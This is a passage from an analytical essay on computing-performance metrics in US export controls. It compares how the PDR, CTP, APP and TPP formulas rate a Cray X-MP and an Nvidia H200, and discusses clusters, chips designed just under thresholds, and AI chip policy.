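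The best-documented cluster was Avalon, which researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States built in April 1998. They used ordinary personal computer technology, with 70 DEC Alpha processors, and finished in four days at a cost of $150,000. The Cox committee gives Avalon's performance as 37,905 MTOPS, more than five times the limit for civilian buyers in tier 3.

Export officials would have given Avalon a far lower rating, because the CTP of computers joined by an ordinary network was that of the fastest one alone. If specially designed fast links had joined the 70 processors, with each counted as one computing element, the CTP would have been about 46 times that of a single processor.

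This distinction made more sense when ordinary networks were slow. The CTP formula gave full credit to special links with a total of 20 megabytes per second at each processor. By the late 1990s, at least seven competing network technologies that offered 100 megabytes per second or more were available almost anywhere. One supplier had over 150 installations in the United States and 17 other countries, including China and India. An interface card cost about $1,500 and a switch about $2,000. Officials at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told the Cox committee that money was the only limit on the computing capability a country could obtain this way, up to about 50,000 MTOPS.

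A cluster with a high total performance was not equivalent to a supercomputer. On 15 October 1997, experts from computer companies and government agencies met to discuss metrics for export control. Most thought that networked processors were fundamentally different from a system one vendor had designed as a whole. Some programs would run well on a cluster, others would need a major redesign, and some would never be competitive. The experts estimated that a "rogue state" would need several years to write the software, by which time the best computers would be about ten times as fast.

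Clusters made the thresholds much less effective, but their MTOPS figures exaggerated how much a buyer gained. The Cox committee reported that a program tuned for a Cray could reach 80 to 90 percent of the peak rate, while programs on parallel computers typically reached only 10 to 20 percent. A parallel computer with a peak of 100 billion operations per second might therefore deliver 10 to 20 billion, about the same as a Cray with a peak between 12 and 24 billion.

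Officials mostly responded by raising the thresholds. According to IT World Canada's *GAO*, they cited clustering as one argument for the 2002 increase. They never found a way to include ordinary networks in the rating.

The same approach has reappeared with AI chips. In April 2025 the Chinese company Huawei introduced CloudMatrix 384, a system that joins 384 of its own Ascend 910C chips with optical links. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated its peak speed at about 300 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, against 180 for Nvidia's system of 72 newer chips. Huawei's system used nearly four times as much electricity, but that is a smaller obstacle in a country with plenty of it. The system reduced what a limit on Nvidia's exports could achieve, though it did not evade the limit, because it contains no Nvidia chips.

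### Cutting the one controlled feature

The October 2022 rule covered an AI chip only if its processing performance and link speed both reached the limits. Nvidia soon offered versions of its two best data-centre chips with slower links for the Chinese market. The A800 replaced the A100, and the H800 replaced the H100. CSET writes that Nvidia designed both chips around the limit on links.

The table gives figures for the versions that fit directly on a server's main board. The link total is the sum of NVLink and the standard connection to the rest of the computer.

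| Chip | Speed × bit length | NVLink, gigabytes per second | All links, gigabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 664 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 464 |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | 1,028 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | 528 |
| 2022 limit | 4,800 | | 600 |

Nvidia left the H800's performance on the arithmetic that matters for AI unchanged. The chip's processing performance was more than three times the limit, but it was still outside the control, which applied only to chips that reached both of two limits.

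Other companies did the same. In July 2023 Intel launched a version of its Gaudi 2 chip in China with 21 network ports instead of 24. Each port carries 100 gigabits per second in each direction, so the change cut the ports' combined rate from 600 to 525 gigabytes per second. The chip's standard connection adds 64, for a total of 589, just under the limit. The Chinese chip designer Biren depended on a factory in Taiwan that also had to follow the American rule. In November 2022 the Financial Times reported that Biren had changed the transfer rate on its website from 640 to 576 gigabytes per second.

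The slower links were a real but limited disadvantage. NVLink mainly connects the chips inside one server, usually eight. Traffic between servers goes through separate network cards, which the rule did not affect. If each chip has to send 30 gigabytes to its neighbours, an H100 needs at least 0.07 seconds and an H800 at least 0.15. Engineers can hide some of that delay by having the chip calculate while it sends.

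The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. According to its technical report of December 2024, it reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, or about 15 percent, for communication. This was a modest loss for a chip with three times the A100's arithmetic speed. The model was competitive with the best American ones of the time.

The Bureau of Industry and Security had reached a similar conclusion by October 2023, when it dropped the limit on links. Its new limits on TPP and performance density put both the A800 and the H800 in the stricter band. The A800 had the same density as the A100, and the H800's was about three times as high.

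### Designing to the edge of every band

The 2023 rule had several limits instead of two, and a chip had to satisfy all of them to remain outside the controls. Nvidia responded with a new set of products. Their TPP and density follow from published speeds and die areas:

| Product | TPP | Die area, square millimetres | Density | Nearest limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.91 | TPP of 2,400 |
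| L20 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.14 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 295 | 5.24 | TPP of 1,600 |
| RTX 4090D | About 4,710 | 609 | 7.7 | TPP of 4,800 for gaming chips |

All four products are within 4 percent of a limit, and the H20 is within 1.4 percent. One product might be this close by chance, but it is not a coincidence that all four are.

The H20 does 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. Dividing that by its die area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of about 2.9. This puts it outside the lighter band, which requires a density of at least 3.2 at that TPP. If its TPP had been 2,400 or more, a density of 1.6 would have been enough to put it in the band.

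The H20's large die helped to keep its density down, so the density limit favored a design that wasted silicon. The die is the same size as the H100's, but the H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's TPP. The formula counts the whole die, including any circuits that Nvidia has disabled. With the same TPP on a die half as large, the H20 would have a density of 5.8 and fall in the lighter band.

The new rule no longer measured interconnect speed, so Nvidia could give the H20 the H100's full NVLink speed of 900 gigabytes per second. The H20's memory is also faster, at 4,000 gigabytes per second against 3,350. A buyer needs almost seven H20s to match the peak arithmetic of one H100, which makes the H20 a poor choice for training. But it can be better than the H100 for running a finished model, where memory speed often matters more.

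The RTX 4090D, a gaming card from December 2023, qualified for the exemption for chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres. The RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,285, above the limit of 4,800 for gaming chips. Nvidia cut the number of processing cores by 11 percent, which brought the 4090D under the limit and, according to the company, made it about 5 percent slower in games. If the 4090D had been a data-centre product, its performance density would have put it in the stricter band.

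In January 2025 Nvidia did the same with the RTX 5090D. Its advertised speed implies a TPP of about 4,750, compared with 6,700 for the ordinary RTX 5090. This time the company kept all the graphics cores and limited only the speed of AI calculations, so gaming performance fell very little.

After the government restricted the H20 by letter in April 2025, designers also had to consider memory bandwidth. The control list gave no figure for it, but Reuters reported in August that the April restrictions set a limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second and that Nvidia was preparing a chip for China, the RTX6000D, with 1,398. The same month, Nvidia introduced a second version of the RTX 5090D, with memory bandwidth reduced from 1,792 to 1,344 gigabytes per second.

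In January 2026, officials apparently set the new TPP limit for case-by-case review just above the performance of an existing chip, AMD's MI325X, which had launched in 2024. Companies can still design later chips to fall just below the limit, which may be why applicants have to explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch.

### Whether designing to a limit is evasion

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) prohibit any action taken with intent to evade them. Hiding the purpose of a processor upgrade or lying about a buyer can break that prohibition. By contrast, a chip whose true specifications are below the limits does not need the licence to be exported. CSET describes Nvidia's 2022 chips as legally developed, and the Bureau responded by changing the licensing rule.

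Nvidia has defended its products on this basis. In November 2022 it said the A800 met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". The second point addresses the old worry about upgrades, in this case that a customer could use software to restore the missing speed. In February 2024 chief executive Jensen Huang told investors that the government wanted to keep Nvidia's latest technology out of China but also wanted the company to succeed there within the restrictions. On this view, manufacturers are expected to sell what the published limits allow.

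Officials have been less consistent. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a particular threshold to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". About a week later she said that Nvidia could and should sell AI chips to China, but not the most powerful ones. The statements are compatible only if officials care about what a chip can do and treat the published limit as an approximation of that.

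That is a reasonable view of what a metric is for, but not every chip near a limit is objectionable. The A800 and H800 kept nearly all the training ability that the 2022 rule was meant to restrict, so officials had good reason to act. The H20 had 85 percent less arithmetic performance than the H100, so for training, the 2023 limits worked much as intended. The H20 was still strong at running models because of its memory speed, which officials had chosen not to limit.

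Restricting such chips individually also has drawbacks. Nvidia recorded a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 stock and purchase commitments after the letter of April 2025, even though the chip was below every published threshold when the company designed it. If a manufacturer cannot rely on the thresholds, it has to ask officials about each design. AMD asked about a chip for China, and Bloomberg reported in March 2024 that the Commerce Department had told the company the chip was too powerful to sell without a licence. Officials dealt with supercomputer manufacturers in a similarly informal way in the 1980s.

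## The four formulas applied to the same hardware

Two pieces of hardware built almost forty years apart show how much a rating depends on the formula. One is the Cray X-MP/48, a 1980s vector supercomputer with four processors and shared memory. Los Alamos used a four-processor X-MP for its measurements in November 1987. The other is the H200, an AI chip that is slower than some others Nvidia already sells and that the US licensing policy of January 2026 names as eligible for case-by-case review.

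### Inputs and assumptions

The Cray figures come mainly from Cray Research's *CRAY X-MP Computer Systems Four-Processor Mainframe Reference Manual* (1986), and the H200 figures are Nvidia's published speeds for calculations on dense matrices.

| Input | Cray X-MP/48 | Nvidia H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors or processing units | 4 | 132 |
| 64-bit floating-point operations, trillions per second | 0.00094 | 67 |
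| 16-bit floating-point operations, trillions per second | None | 989 |
| 8-bit floating-point operations, trillions per second | None | 1,979 |
| Logic die area, square millimetres | Not applicable | 814 |

The Cray's clock ticks every 8.5 nanoseconds, and each processor can finish one floating-point addition and one multiplication per tick. Its calculations rest on these further assumptions:

- Floating-point numbers have 64 bits, and the shortest fixed-point numbers have 24.
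- The memory holds 8 million words, which takes 23 address bits.
- From start to finish, a fixed-point addition takes two ticks and a fixed-point multiplication four. A floating-point addition takes six, the figure that the University of Edinburgh's *Functional units in the CRAY-1* gives for Cray's earlier machine, and a floating-point multiplication takes seven.
- For composite theoretical performance (CTP), each processor has three computing elements: a floating-point adder, a floating-point multiplier and a 64-bit fixed-point adder.

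The CTP calculation for the H200 treats each of the 132 processing units as one adder and one multiplier, both with a word length of 8 bits, and assumes they all share memory. It leaves out the chip's ordinary arithmetic circuits, which would add about 5 percent. For adjusted peak performance (APP), the H200 gets the lower weight of 0.3 because it handles numbers in groups of 32, and a chip needs registers that hold at least 64 to count as a vector processor.

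### The results

| Metric | Cray X-MP/48 | Nvidia H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Processing data rate (PDR), millions of bits per second | 5,060 to 22,250 | No sensible answer |
| CTP, MTOPS | 117.6 × (1 + 7 × 0.75) + 4 × 0.75 × 39.2 = 853 | 1,979 million × 0.417 × 0.75 = 619 million |
| APP, weighted teraflops (WT) | 0.9 × 0.00094 = 0.00085 | 0.3 × 67 = 20.1 |
| Total processing performance (TPP) | Undefined; 0.00094 × 64 = 0.06 for the whole machine | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 |
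| Performance density | Undefined | 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4 |

The H200 is about 24,000 times as powerful as the Cray by APP, 263,000 times by TPP and 726,000 times by CTP. The hardware is the same in each comparison, so the thirtyfold spread comes entirely from the formulas.

PDR gives the Cray four different ratings because the definitions don't settle how to measure instruction length or execution time. Datapro's *Cray Research Supercomputers* (1987) lists instructions of 16 and 32 bits, and the arithmetic ones use only registers, so an exporter could use 16 bits as the length. But adding a number from memory takes at least two instructions, and for that case the rule in HK Historical Laws sets the length at 16 bits plus the address bits, for a total of 39. Execution time could mean either the full time of an operation or the interval between results.

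| Instruction length | Execution time | PDR of one processor | Total PDR of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | Start to finish | 1,560 | 5,060 |
| 16 bits | Interval between results | 4,140 | 13,460 |
| 39 bits | Start to finish | 2,670 | 8,680 |
| 39 bits | Interval between results | 6,850 | 22,250 |

In the last row, for example, the floating-point rate is (39 + 0.40 × 24 + 0.15 × 64) ÷ 0.0085 = 6,847 million bits per second, and the total for four processors is 3.25 times that rate. All four readings also assume that registers count as the storage nearest the processor, which Lawrence found was not settled.

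The problem with PDR is more basic for the H200, because the formula assumes one operation per instruction. A single instruction can make the chip multiply two small tables of numbers, which takes thousands of operations. The number of processors is also unclear. The chip has 16,896 ordinary 32-bit arithmetic circuits, which an official could treat as one processor or as 16,896 processors sharing a memory. The second reading makes the rating more than 12,000 times as high, and neither reading includes the circuits that do most of the AI work.

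CTP can be calculated for both machines, but the result depends on what counts as a computing element. Each Cray processor also has a unit that calculates reciprocals, which it uses for division. The Bureau of Export Administration's 1994 rule covered such units, and counting them at one result per tick raises the Cray's rating from 853 to 1,206 MTOPS. Either figure made the Cray a supercomputer under the 1991 definition, which set the threshold at 195 MTOPS, but not after February 1994, when the threshold rose to 1,500 MTOPS. The H200's CTP is also uncertain, because its circuits multiply 8-bit numbers but add the results to a longer running total. If that total has 32 bits and the exporter uses this length for the additions, the rating rises from 619 million to about 805 million MTOPS.

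APP is the easiest of the older formulas to apply. The Cray just meets the definition of a vector processor, because each of its processors has eight vector registers of 64 numbers.

TPP applies to chips, but each Cray processor consisted of many small chips, none of which could do a complete multiplication and addition of this kind. The figure of 0.06 is calculated as if the whole machine were one chip. Performance density cannot be calculated for the Cray, because the formula counts only dies with non-planar transistors, which no commercial product used yet.

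### Precision

The largest differences come from how the formulas treat short numbers. CTP gives a 16-bit operation half the weight of a 64-bit one, TPP gives it a quarter, and APP gives it none. Consider a chip that doubles its speed whenever the numbers become half as long:

| Number length | Operations, trillions per second | After CTP's weighting | After TPP's weighting, with 64 bits as 1 | Counted in APP |
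|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 32 bits | 200 | 133 | 100 | 0 |
| 16 bits | 400 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| 8 bits | 800 | 333 | 100 | 0 |

TPP gives each of this chip's modes the same rating, so a manufacturer can't lower the chip's rating by removing one. CTP would rate the chip more than three times as high with its 8-bit mode as with no short-number modes. This sensitivity to short modes was a nuisance in the 1990s, when cheap processors gained multimedia circuits that scientists hardly used. Most useful AI computation uses short numbers, so CTP's high weights for them might reflect a chip's value for AI better than APP's weight of zero.

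The choice of formula can reverse a ranking. Nvidia's B300, an AI chip launched in 2025, can perform only about 1.3 trillion 64-bit arithmetic operations per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security's guide to APP includes a 1,024-processor Cray X1E, a vector supercomputer.

| Hardware | 64-bit operations, trillions per second | APP, WT | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cray X1E, 1,024 processors | 18.4 | 16.6 | About 1,180 for the whole machine |
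| Nvidia H200 | 67 | 20.1 | 15,832 |
| Nvidia B300 | About 1.3 | About 0.4 | At least 36,000 |

The B300 has the lowest APP of the three, about one-fortieth that of the supercomputer from the 2000s. But it has the highest TPP, at least thirty times the supercomputer's. This TPP figure uses only the B300's 8-bit speed, and using its 4-bit speed would raise it further.

Neither order is wrong, because a laboratory that simulates explosions in 64-bit arithmetic would get little from a B300, and a company that trains language models would have no use for the X1E. A chip's TPP does not show whether it is suited to simulation or AI. A chip that did 247 trillion 64-bit operations per second and nothing else would have the same TPP as the H200, though it could be almost four times as fast at simulation. US rules cover 64-bit performance separately, with APP for computers and a 64-bit limit for supercomputers.

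### Aggregation

PDR, CTP and APP all rate a complete machine. PDR and CTP count extra processors at less than their full value, while APP rates the four-processor Cray at four times one processor.

TPP covers one chip, or at most the chips mounted together on a board, and leaves out the size of the cluster. A common arrangement for the H200 is a server with eight chips joined by NVLink, with a standard network such as InfiniBand between servers:

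| | One H200 | One server with 8 | 1,000 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTP, millions of MTOPS | 619 | 1,920 | 1,920 |
| APP, WT | 20.1 | 161 | 161 |
| TPP of each chip | 15,832 | 15,832 | 15,832 |
| Sum of all chips' TPP, millions | 0.016 | 0.13 | 127 |

Because CTP and APP excluded standard networks, an 8,000-chip cluster that could train a large model would have the same rating as one of its servers.

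CTP's figure for the server also shows that its constants are badly outdated. When groups of computing elements have separate memories, the position of the first element in a group determines the coefficient for the whole group. Each H200 has 264 elements, so the second chip starts at position 265, and it and all later chips count at only 30 percent. An official who treated each chip as two large elements would calculate about 4,500 million MTOPS for the same server.

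The sum of TPP in the last row has no such complications, but it restricts a buyer only where a rule refers to it, as with PDR's cumulative rate in the 1980s. One such rule is the November 2026 limit of 12 million TPP on remote access through data centres. An exporter applying for a licence for AI products also had to add up the TPP of every chip and state the total, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations as of August 2026.

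Hardware can also limit the size of a cluster. Goodman and colleagues suggested special circuit boards for transputers, with links that ended before the edge of the board, so that processors could work together on one board but not communicate with those on another. This would have limited aggregation without a formula, unless buyers moved the chips to ordinary boards.

### Normalisation

Only performance density divides by area. The other metrics increase with the amount of hardware, so a large machine built from slow parts can have the same rating as a small machine built from fast ones.

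If a company halves a chip's area by moving the design to a newer process and keeps its speed constant, the chip's PDR, CTP, APP and TPP stay the same but its density doubles. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 700 square millimetres has a density of 2.9 and falls outside both control bands. At 350 square millimetres, its density is 5.7, which puts it in the lighter band.

A manufacturer can do the reverse and enlarge a die, but current lithography machines, which print the circuits on silicon, can expose only about 858 square millimetres at a time. To avoid the lighter band by area alone, a chip with a TPP of 2,400 would need more than 1,500 square millimetres, and therefore at least two dies. At a TPP of 2,399, a single die of about 750 square millimetres is enough. This difference is much of the reason a design just below 2,400 is attractive.

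### Checking a rating

A data sheet usually has enough information to calculate APP. It is also enough for TPP if it lists the speed for dense matrices separately from the higher speed for matrices with many zeros. Performance density also requires the die area, which data sheets often omit. An exporter can ask the manufacturer for it. An official who doubts the answer can open the package and measure the die, though this usually ruins the chip.

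Calculating PDR or CTP requires a technical manual, and even a good manual may not be enough to determine the rating. Older four-processor X-MPs have a clock period of 9.5 nanoseconds and a CTP of 763 MTOPS, while newer ones have a clock period of 8.5 nanoseconds and a CTP of 853 MTOPS. An official could tell them apart by serial number, but Cray Research's manual places the change at number 213 in its revision record and at number 406 in its section on the clock.

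Current chips have a similar problem. Nvidia's 16-bit speed for the H200 is based on a clock of 1.83 billion ticks per second, but its 64-bit speed is based on 1.98 billion. At the higher clock, the 16-bit circuits would reach about 1,070 trillion operations per second and the TPP would be about 17,100, or 8 percent more. The rule avoids the question by using the speed the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. An inspector who read the maximum clock speed from the chip could get a different number, which could matter because several of Nvidia's chips for China were within 2 percent of a limit.

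A benchmark can prove that a chip is above a limit but not below it. A TPP of 2,400 corresponds to 150 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If a test program reaches 155 trillion, the chip is over the limit regardless of the figure on its data sheet. If the program reaches only 130 trillion, the chip may be slower than the limit or the program may be inefficient.

Inspecting the chip itself is most useful when a manufacturer has disabled part of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2006 guide covered computers that the manufacturer could speed up later for a fee. It rated them as shipped if only the manufacturer or its agent could make the change, and it required a new calculation after any upgrade. The guide did not count spare processors that programs could not use. For an AI chip, an inspector would need to know whether the manufacturer disabled the circuits permanently or with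 software that a customer might replace, which a speed test on the day of delivery cannot show.

Simpler formulas are easier to check, and simplicity was one aim of the October 2023 rule. One commenter had complained that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 version. The Bureau of Industry and Security disagreed but changed the chip entry's text to simplify the calculation.

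### What recent analysts take from the earlier controls

Analysts who write about AI chip thresholds seem to rarely discuss PDR, CTP and APP, and there is no firm evidence that these older formulas shaped TPP. Much of the recent work still deals with the same problems.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argue that computing power is practical to regulate because governments can detect it, deny access to it and count it, and because very few companies supply the best chips. The first three reasons also applied to Cray supercomputers. AI chips differ most from the microprocessors of the 1990s in how few companies supply the best ones.

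Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown (2023) argued that as hardware and software become more efficient, more people can afford a given AI capability, while the largest spenders use the same improvements to reach new capabilities first. Even if a fixed limit on chips still keeps a buyer behind the leaders, it therefore gradually stops preventing any particular use of AI. The MTOPS thresholds failed in this way as the machines below them became good enough for more and more military work.

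In August 2025 John Moolenaar, the chairman of the US House committee on competition with China, proposed a "rolling technical threshold" that would let American firms sell China chips at most slightly better than the best ones Chinese firms made in volume. The limit would rise as Chinese production improved. He also wanted to limit China's total computing power for AI to a tenth of America's. The rolling threshold closely resembles the government's policy in the 1990s and 2000s, when it said it set computer thresholds just above what buyers could get from non-American sources.

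Such a rule would need evidence about supply, which was the weak point of the 2002 increase. SemiAnalysis's estimate for Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 implies a TPP of about 12,500 per chip. If Huawei can make those chips in volume, the H200's TPP is only 27 percent higher and it might qualify, but if production is small or unreliable, the right comparison is a much slower chip. Officials would probably find it harder to get the facts about Chinese chip factories than about the computer makers of 2002.

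The Commerce Department has preferred periodic review to an automatic formula. When it tightened the rules in October 2023, Secretary Gina Raimondo expected updates at least once a year. One commenter asked the department to publish its reasons for the current limits, or at least show them to its technical advisers, much as Lawrence had asked in 1989 for the reasons behind PDR. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it tried to share this background with the advisers and encouraged them to take "a fresh look at the controls on a regular basis", whatever the original rationale.

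Export controls can also be based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The AI Diffusion Rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) and since rescinded, added a control on the weights, or parameters, of certain advanced AI models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Counting operations takes into account the whole cluster and the length of the training run, which TPP leaves out. But the count can't be used to classify a chip at the time of sale, and officials have to rely on the developer's records.

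### Few suppliers and very large orders

The history of MTOPS is an imperfect guide to AI chips, partly because the suppliers differ. Goodman and colleagues considered ordinary microprocessors hard to control in the early 1990s because companies had made them in volumes of 100,000 or more and sold them widely outside the COCOM countries. Custom parts were easier to control because they came in smaller numbers, had limited distribution and were hard to replace.

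Leading AI chips fit neither description well. Companies make them by the million, like microprocessors, but Nvidia designs most of them, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all of the best ones, and three firms dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Buyers have few equally good alternatives outside that supply chain. In this respect the chips are more like the vector supercomputers of the 1980s, which came from a few firms in the United States and Japan and which governments controlled with some success. The comparison would weaken if Huawei's production grew.

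Training a leading AI model also takes far more hardware than weapons work did in the 1990s. A weapons laboratory could then do valuable work with one fast computer, so a few machines bought under false pretences could defeat the control. A training run of 10^26 operations, on chips averaging 40 percent of their 16-bit peak, would need about 32,500 H200s to finish in 90 days. Smuggling that many is possible, but it is much harder to hide than buying four workstations, and the buyer also needs a building and a power supply to match. A chip threshold can therefore slow training even if some chips are smuggled.

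Running a trained model is closer to the older situation. A model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters fits in the memory of one H200, so a military user who needs only a few copies can run them on a handful of chips.
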